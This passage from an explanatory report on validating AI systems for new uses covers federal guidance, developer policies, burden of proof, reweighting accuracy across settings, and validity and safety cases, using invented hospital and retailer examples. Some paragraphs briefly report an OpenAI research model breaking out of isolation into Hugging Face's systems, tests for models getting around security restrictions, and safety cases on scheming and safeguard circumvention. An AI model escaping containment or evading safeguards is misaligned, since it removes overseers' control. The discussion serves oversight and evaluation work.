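Doctors have more freedom than manufacturers. Federal law lets a practitioner treat a patient with a legally marketed device for an unapproved purpose, though the manufacturer generally may not promote that purpose. Collins compared the use of risk scores in sentencing to this off-label use. The law leaves the decision to the doctor, who can examine the patient and consider other evidence before acting. A hospital that sends home every patient who doesn't trigger an alert doesn't use the doctor's judgment, so the case for off-label freedom is much weaker there, whether or not the law allows it.

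### Voluntary advice and federal agencies

For most other uses of AI, the main federal guidance on validity is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. It recommends that organisations demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it, and document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. Mukundan and colleagues note that the accompanying Playbook also recommends consulting experts in the field and responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. This is good advice, but a developer and its customer could each assume that the other has followed it.

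Federal agencies must follow firmer rules for their own AI. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget covers "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Screening applicants for federal jobs is one of its examples. Before the use begins, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice, and write an assessment that states the purpose and expected benefits. It must then keep monitoring the system.

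The memorandum puts the burden on the user even when the vendor holds the data. An agency that cannot inspect the model or its training data has to test it another way, for instance by sending it queries and studying the answers. The duties depend on what the agency does with the output, so an agency that began using an email chatbot to rank applicants would have to meet them for the new use. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems, which include many of the military uses that Khlaaf and colleagues worry about.

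### What developers allow, and what they review

Developers set their own conditions. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. For some uses that directly affect consumers, Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to check the output and the customer to disclose that AI was involved. The retailer could probably satisfy such terms by having a recruiter check each ranking, without any evidence that the people ranked highest make better employees.

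Such terms may also leave the developer with more responsibility in Europe than it expects. A policy that allows hiring decisions with human review does not clearly exclude hiring. If the Commission keeps the presumption in its draft guidelines, a developer that relies on this wording could count as the provider of a high-risk hiring system.

Developers usually describe a model's intended uses in general terms in the documents they publish with it. In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google recommends the model for work such as coding and handling long documents. These are kinds of task, so a buyer can't tell from the list which decisions the test results would support. Meta is more explicit about what it leaves to others in its card for Llama 4, from the same year. It treats unlisted languages as outside the intended use, acknowledges that its testing could not cover every scenario,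 and tells developers to run safety tests for their own applications before deploying them.

OpenAI now reviews its own new uses of a model more formally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes research, deployment to staff and deployment to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move between these stages, according to *OpenAI Publishes Safety Measures for AI in Development in Three Stages* (title translated from Japanese; Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). OpenAI had tightened its requirements after a research model broke out of its isolation in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

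During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff use is a very different setting, where the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Before release, it adds more safety tests, tries automated attacks and re-examines the warnings that its monitors raised during staff use. Outside organisations test the most capable models.

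These reviews address a problem that Barrett and colleagues found in DeepMind's safety case, which did not define "internal deployment". Each review concerns a known change in who can use the model and what it can reach. But release is the last stage, and it covers everything customers do afterwards, so a retailer that switches from using the model for drafting emails to ranking applicants does not trigger another review. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the evidence is sufficient, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

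OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It describes full safety cases as a goal the company has not yet reached.

### Should the maker or the user bear the burden?

The user knows the setting better than the developer does. In the hypothetical hospital that used an urgency model to choose which patients its nurses phoned, the developer could not have known how many calls the nurses could make or whether the calls would help. A developer that had to validate every possible use would probably forbid many useful ones. The user also chose the new use and expects to benefit from it, which is a good reason for the user to pay for the evidence.

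But the maker holds the test data and knows more about how the model fails, and many users could not produce convincing evidence alone. Suppose the retailer hires 60 people a year and compares the chatbot's rankings of them with their later performance. That study would be too small to show much, like most single-employer studies of hiring tests. Only the chatbot company is well placed to collect results from many retailers. If 100 similar retailers sent in theirs, the standard error would fall to a tenth of its size, assuming the correlation was the same everywhere.

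Even with pooling, the retailer would have some work to do. As with the GATB, the average might hide large differences between employers. The results would also come only from people the retailers had hired, so they would provide little evidence about rejected applicants.

Mukundan and colleagues propose dividing the burden of proof according to who can supply the evidence. The provider would show what the system can do and where it is known to fail, and the deployer would justify using it for its own people and for the decision it makes. An assessor would examine whether the evidence from both supports the claimed use, and should be independent where mistakes would be severe or the organisation has a reason to judge itself leniently. Deployers could save work by sharing evidence, but each would still have to justify its own use.

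In the retailer's case, the chatbot company might test whether the ranking changes when two applicants describe the same experience in different words. The retailer would check whether applicants near its cut-off really differ in how well they do the job. The assessor might notice that both had studied only English-language applications, while a third of the retailer's applicants write in Polish.

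Dividing the burden this way seems better than placing it all on either side, but it depends on the provider handing over its half of the evidence. The AI Act would not require a provider to do that if it had clearly ruled out use in hiring. A small employer may also be unable to produce its own half, in which case it should not use the ranking to reject applicants.

If neither the maker nor the user has to show that a new use is supported, the burden falls on the people being judged. An applicant whom the retailer rejects for supposedly lacking diligence would have to prove that the score was wrong, without access to the model or to other people's results. The parents in the Chicago IQ case were in a similar position, and they lost. Mukundan and colleagues argue that institutions should have to support the claims they rely on about people, and that people should be able to challenge those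 claims without having to prove what they are really like.

Who has the burden of proof matters little, though, if the use goes ahead when nobody has met it. Wisconsin's highest court acknowledged that the state had not validated COMPAS for its own population, but let judges keep using it with a warning. Mukundan and colleagues would instead narrow the use or withhold it until the evidence improved. They would still allow a controlled trial with safeguards. The retailer could have the chatbot rank applicants, keep the rankings hidden from the recruiters who choose whom to interview, and compare the rankings with later performance.

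## How can an argument be carried over to a new use, step by step?

An organisation that has to justify a new use can usually keep part of the old argument. The procedure below is one way to work out which part, using Kane's chain of inferences from test results to a decision.

1. State the new claim and the decision it will support.
2. List what differs from the old use.
3. Match each difference to the inference it threatens.
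4. Sort the old evidence into what still stands, what stands under an assumption, and what fails.
5. Test the weak inferences, starting with any whose failure would make the other tests pointless.
6. Set limits on the use, decide how to monitor it, and choose in advance a result that would end it.

The invented hospital can try this on its plan to let the clinic's urgency model choose which discharged patients the nurses phone. The new claim is that patients whose replies the model flags will benefit more from a call than those it doesn't flag. Writing this down reveals a problem, because the clinic never studied phone calls.

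For the second step, the hospital needs a good description of the old use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state what further evidence would extend their findings beyond the people and tasks they studied. If the clinic's evaluators had done this, the hospital could have started from their list.

| What differs | Inference it threatens | Old evidence |
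|---|---|---|
| The model also sees the discharge summary | Generalization, from the tested configuration to the new one | Fails, unless the hospital leaves out the summary |
| Patients are answering a prompt, often at length | Generalization, from the clinic's messages to these replies | Stands if the model does as well on each type of message as before |
| Patients may learn which words bring a call | Generalization, from the first replies to later ones | Stands until patients change how they write |
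| Nurses need to know who would benefit from a call | Extrapolation, from urgency to benefit | Fails |
| Patients without a flag get no call | Decision, from expected benefit to a place on the call list | Fails, because nobody has compared ways of allocating calls |

The new use doesn't affect the scoring inference, because the doctors' labels on the clinic's messages are as good as before. The hospital can remove the difference in the first row by running the model on the reply alone, as the clinic did, which can take less work than testing the effect of that difference.

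People who want a project to go ahead will be tempted to say that most of the old evidence "stands under an assumption". The hospital can guard against this by writing, next to each assumption, a finding that would refute it.

### Transport: reweighting the old results

When evidence supports an assumption, the hospital can sometimes calculate what to expect in the new setting. This is called transport. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities, the researchers can multiply the effect for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, then add up the results.

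The same sum works for a model's accuracy, with types of message in place of age groups:

$$\text{new accuracy} = \sum_{\text{types}} (\text{old accuracy on the type}) \times (\text{share of the type in the new use})$$

Suppose the model was right about 95% of short messages and 75% of long ones. At the clinic, 80% of messages are short, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 91%. Among discharged patients, only 30% of replies are short, so the expected accuracy is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70, or 81%. The hospital can work this out before labelling any replies, because it only has to count how many are long.

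The calculation assumes that accuracy within each type is the same in both uses, and that the clinic tested every type that occurs in the new one. If the second assumption fails, the hospital can still calculate a range for the overall accuracy. Suppose 10% of replies are photographs of wounds, which the clinic never received, and the other 90% have the mix above. The overall accuracy is then between 73%, if the model gets every photograph wrong, and 83%, if it gets every one right.

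The first assumption can fail just because urgent messages are rarer. Suppose the model catches 40% of urgent long messages and correctly clears 90% of the others. At the clinic, where 30% of long messages are urgent, it classifies 75% of them correctly. If only 2% are urgent, it classifies 89% correctly but still misses 60% of the urgent ones. The hospital should therefore transport sensitivity and specificity separately. To transport sensitivity, it needs to know what share of the *urgent* replies are long, which requires labelling some replies.

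The calculation does not work if the decision changes. The 95% and 75% are rates of correct answers to the question "Is this message urgent?" The nurses need to know whether a patient would benefit from a call, so the old rates do not apply to any type of reply, however the hospital weights them. Suppose the model flags 20% of replies, 40% of patients would benefit from a call, and the flags are unrelated to who would benefit. The flags would then be right for 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.60, or 56% of patients, compared with the 81% the formula predicted and the 60% the hospital would get by flagging nobody.

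### When message length stands in for something else

Even if the question stays the same, the types have to reflect whatever makes a message hard for the model. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers do not know people's ages, so they use language proficiency as a stand-in, and it differs between the two cities. The Los Angeles result applies to New York without reweighting if New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learned the language younger, but not if the cities differ in age. The proficiency data are the same in both cases, so the researchers have to find out why the cities differ.

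Message length could mislead the hospital in the same way. Suppose the model is right about 95% of messages that describe one problem and 70% of those that describe several. At the clinic, 80% of long messages describe several problems, so the model gets 75% of long messages right. But discharged patients may write long replies because the check-in text asks them five questions. If only 20% of those long replies describe several problems, the model will be right about 90% of them, and about 92% of all replies if the short ones each describe one problem. The estimate of 81% would then be far too low. At another hospital, the estimate could just as easily be too high.

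Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams of what causes what, and mark every point at which two settings might work differently. Leaving a point unmarked assumes that the settings are alike there. If every point is marked, the old results can't contribute anything. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) addresses how to decide from such a diagram whether the two settings have enough in common for results to carry over. The answer depends on the accuracy of the diagram, and drawing it requires knowledge of both settings.

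They also complain that researchers prefer listing threats to stating assumptions, because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. The warnings Wisconsin attached to its risk scores were such a list. An assumption such as "long replies are as hard for the model as the clinic's long messages were" is more useful, because the hospital can check it. If doctors label 100 long replies, the standard error is at most about 4 percentage points whether accuracy is near 75% or 90%, small enough to tell the two apart.

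The shares also have to describe the replies that patients send once the model is in use. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that if a trial shows cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies will rush to sell cholesterol-lowering products, and the old cholesterol figures will no longer describe the population. Likewise, if patients learn that a long reply is more likely to bring a call, the shares the hospital counted before the launch will be out of date.

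### Two hundred phone calls before seven thousand labels

Before labeling thousands of replies to measure the model's sensitivity, the hospital should test the inference that flags indicate who would benefit from a call, and this test can be small. If the inference is wrong, it doesn't matter how accurately flags indicate urgency.

Nurses could phone 100 flagged and 100 unflagged patients, chosen at random, and record whether each call uncovers a gap in the patient's understanding or follow-up care. They should not know which patients the model flagged. Suppose they find a gap in 44 of the flagged patients and 39 of the others. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 19. The flags may be slightly better than random selection, but that is a poor reason to deny unflagged patients a call.

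Even if the flags had been better at finding gaps, the hospital would still have needed a trial that randomly assigned flagged patients to a call or no call, to test whether the calls helped. Suppose 10% of patients without a call go to an emergency department within a week, and calls reduce this by 28%, the reduction that Du and colleagues found in British Columbia. The trial would need about 1,570 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether flagged patients benefit more from calls than other patients would require a second, larger trial.

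After the 200 calls, the hospital drops the plan. But a few discharged patients do send urgent replies, which may sit unread for hours, and the model could alert the staff on duty to them. This is much closer to the job the model did at the clinic, and the hospital mainly needs to know what share of urgent replies the model catches.

### How large does a local test have to be?

The number of urgent replies needed to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is approximately

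$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If the hospital expects a sensitivity near 0.90 and wants to be within 0.05 of the true figure, it needs 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05², or about 139 urgent replies. Only 2% of replies are urgent, so doctors would have to label roughly 7,000 to find that many. At half a minute each, that takes about 58 hours.

Reading only the flagged replies would save most of this work, but it would not show what the model misses. The hospital could instead accept a wider margin. For a margin of 0.10, it needs only 35 urgent replies, which means labeling about 1,750 replies in total. If it wants the narrower margin for a group that sends a tenth of the replies, such as patients who write in Spanish, it needs about 70,000 replies or a way to collect more from that group.

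The formula depends on a guess about the sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 0.75, 139 urgent replies give a margin of 0.07, which would still be enough to show that the model had done much worse than expected.

Suppose the hospital decides beforehand that the model must catch at least 80% of urgent replies. Doctors label 7,000 replies and find 140 urgent ones. The model flagged 122 of these, or 87%, with a confidence interval from about 82% to 93%, so it passes. It also wrongly flagged 10% of the other 6,860 replies, so its overall accuracy is about 90%. This is much closer to the estimate based on the number of problems than to the one based on length.

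The hospital can now reach a verdict on each inference for both uses.

| Inference | Choosing whom the nurses phone | Alerting staff to urgent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the doctors' labels to the clinic's results | Stands | Stands |
| Generalization: from the clinic's messages to discharged patients' replies | Stands for urgency, after the local test | Stands, after the local test |
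| Extrapolation: from the model's flags to what staff need to know | Fails, because nurses found gaps almost as often without a flag | Stands, because staff need to know which replies are urgent |
| Decision: from a flag to an action | Unsupported, because nobody has shown that flagged patients gain more from a call | Stands if staff have time to read the flagged replies and still check the rest |

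The last condition is easy to meet. If 100 replies arrive each day, the model flags about 12, of which about two are urgent. Reading the ten harmless replies takes a few minutes. Under the original plan, the same rate of false alarms would have used up ten phone calls.

In the sixth step, the hospital limits the use to the tested version of the model, reading only replies. A doctor also reads 100 randomly chosen unflagged replies a week, or 1,300 a quarter. If the model still works as it did in the test, the doctor should find about four urgent ones each quarter. The hospital might decide to suspend the alerts if the doctor finds eight in a quarter. With the model working as tested, the doctor would find eight or more by chance in about 4% of quarters, but if its sensitivity had fallen to 60%, the doctor would find that many in about 90% of quarters.

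### Validity cases and safety cases

Several groups have proposed ways to write down an argument like this and keep it current. Mukundan and colleagues call theirs a Validity Case. The institution using a system answers seven questions:

- What claim will support the decision?
- Do the observations support that meaning?
- What could undermine the inference?
- Why does the evidence apply here?
- What reliance is justified?
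- Who must answer a challenge?
- When must reliance change?

An assessor then reaches one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim makes sense but lacks evidence, the institution must find some, narrow the use or hold off. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may go ahead with that use alone. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the use and reconsider past decisions. In the hospital's case, the claim behind the plan for the nurses' calls makes sense but lacks evidence, while the evidence for the alerts supports a limited use.

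The Validity Case also names who can suspend the system and which changes, such as a new model, patient population or workflow, require another review. Mukundan and colleagues want the limits built into the software and staff procedures, because a restriction that appears only in technical documents may have little effect. The hospital could send the flags to the staff on duty and keep the flags off the nurses' call list.

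Safety cases usually start from a claim about a system's risk, and much recent work concerns what happens when the system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template whose main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this by showing that it followed its change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that measurements from live use stay within preset limits.

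That is a sensible way to check a new version in the same job, but it would not have helped with the nurses' calls. A new version could match the old one on every test of urgency and still be useless for choosing whom to phone. Lee and colleagues also allow an argument by analogy between related systems, but warn that it gets weaker as the systems or their contexts diverge. Their example is a diagnostic tool that has the same architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and differs only in its interface. Even this analogy could fail if the new interface moved a warning to where doctors overlook it.

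In their case study, two people normally score each bid for a government contract, and a pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o. Across 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency between the reviewers averaged 2.8% with the model and 3.0% with two people, both below the 5% limit. This comparison supports the claim that the mixed pair is about as consistent as the human pair. It does not show that either pair picks the best supplier, since two reviewers can agree on a bad one. It also does not support letting the model score bids alone, because every result came from a pair that included a person.

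A warning is most useful if it comes early enough to act on. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that keeps paying people to try to get around its safeguards after release, and updates its estimate of the risk as they succeed or fail. If the developer needs a month to fix a problem, its risk forecast for the coming month has to stay below the limit. The hospital could use the same reasoning. If the model's sensitivity is falling by 2 percentage points a month and a replacement takes three months to arrange, the hospital should start arranging one at 86%, so that it is ready by the time sensitivity reaches the minimum of 80%.

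*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows what can happen without such rules. DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme also covered its "immediate successors" within four months, and no measurable result would have ended that period early. Meanwhile, the company was working to make its models better at planning and understanding their situation, which makes them more useful but undermines the argument that they cannot scheme. The reviewers warn that a safety case with no way to maintain it "degrades silently". Their own review took three months, so a company that waited for a similar review would have only one of the four months left.

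*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise calls for safety cases that developers maintain throughout a system's life. OpenAI's proposed guidelines for its training runs include a condition for withdrawal. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training* (title translated from Chinese; 2026). Another team member also looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer has a veto. A hospital could easily adopt the dissenting report by asking a doctor who opposes the project to write it.

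The Validity Case is the better starting point for a new use because assessors begin with the decision and then check whether the old evidence is relevant to it. The safety-case methods handle updates better because they set numerical limits and deadlines, which Mukundan and colleagues leave to each institution. Both approaches need more testing. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether different assessors would reach the same findings, or whether decisions would improve.

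### What if a model has too many uses?

A company may use one general-purpose model for hundreds of jobs, and its staff may invent new ones every week. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. At that rate, reviewing 500 uses would take one person about 167 years. A rule that nobody can follow may be worse than a less demanding one, because staff will ignore it even where it matters.

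But most uses need far less work. Mukundan and colleagues would make reviews more thorough as the consequences become more severe and the evidence harder to interpret. An office that wants a model to tidy up meeting notes can try it on 20 sets of notes and ask people to report mistakes. An alert that staff use alongside their normal checks might need the 1,750 labels. If the hospital wanted to stop reading unflagged replies altogether, it should have the full 7,000 labels, a separate check on each large group of patients, and a reviewer from outside the project.

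A company can also group uses that make similar demands on the model. It could use Zhou and colleagues' rating scales to form the groups. If two jobs need about the same level of reasoning and subject knowledge, results from one are some evidence about the other. The company could then test the hardest job in each group and spot-check the rest. Such groups have limits, as did the five families into which the US Employment Service sorted 12,000 jobs.

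One limit is that two uses can make identical demands on the model but have different purposes. Solving an equation is the same task whether the user is an engineer or a pupil. But Mukundan and colleagues describe a 2025 field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in which access to GPT-4 improved performance in mathematics practice but left students doing worse than a control group once they had to work without it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided this harm. A company that grouped uses only by question difficulty would have put the engineer and the pupil in the same group.

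Hospitals can also save work by pooling results. If 20 hospitals use the same model to flag the same kind of reply, each can label 350 replies instead of 7,000, and together they will have the 139 or so urgent ones they need for an average. Each hospital would have only about seven urgent replies, so it could not tell whether its own patients were unusual.

These replies work best when the range of inputs is known. When people can ask a chatbot anything, nobody knows what mix of requests to expect, and the mix may change in response to its answers. The transport formula can't be applied without the share of each kind of request. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an average benchmark score can't serve as a guarantee then. They suggest restricting the workflow until its inputs are predictable, or testing a set of plausible scenarios and claiming no more than those tests support.

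None of these methods can easily rule out rare disasters either. If a model completes 300 tests without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (with 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 tests that represent the new use, with no failures. Where one failure could kill somebody, the company will usually have to rely on safeguards outside the model, such as a person who checks each action.

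Matching the amount of evidence to the stakes of each use can also miss harm that builds up across many small uses. Suppose 500 landlords use the same chatbot to sort enquiries from tenants, and it tends to put people with foreign names lower on the list. Each landlord might reasonably treat the use as minor, since a tenant who gets no reply can try elsewhere. But the next landlord uses the same chatbot, and no single landlord gets enough enquiries to notice the pattern.
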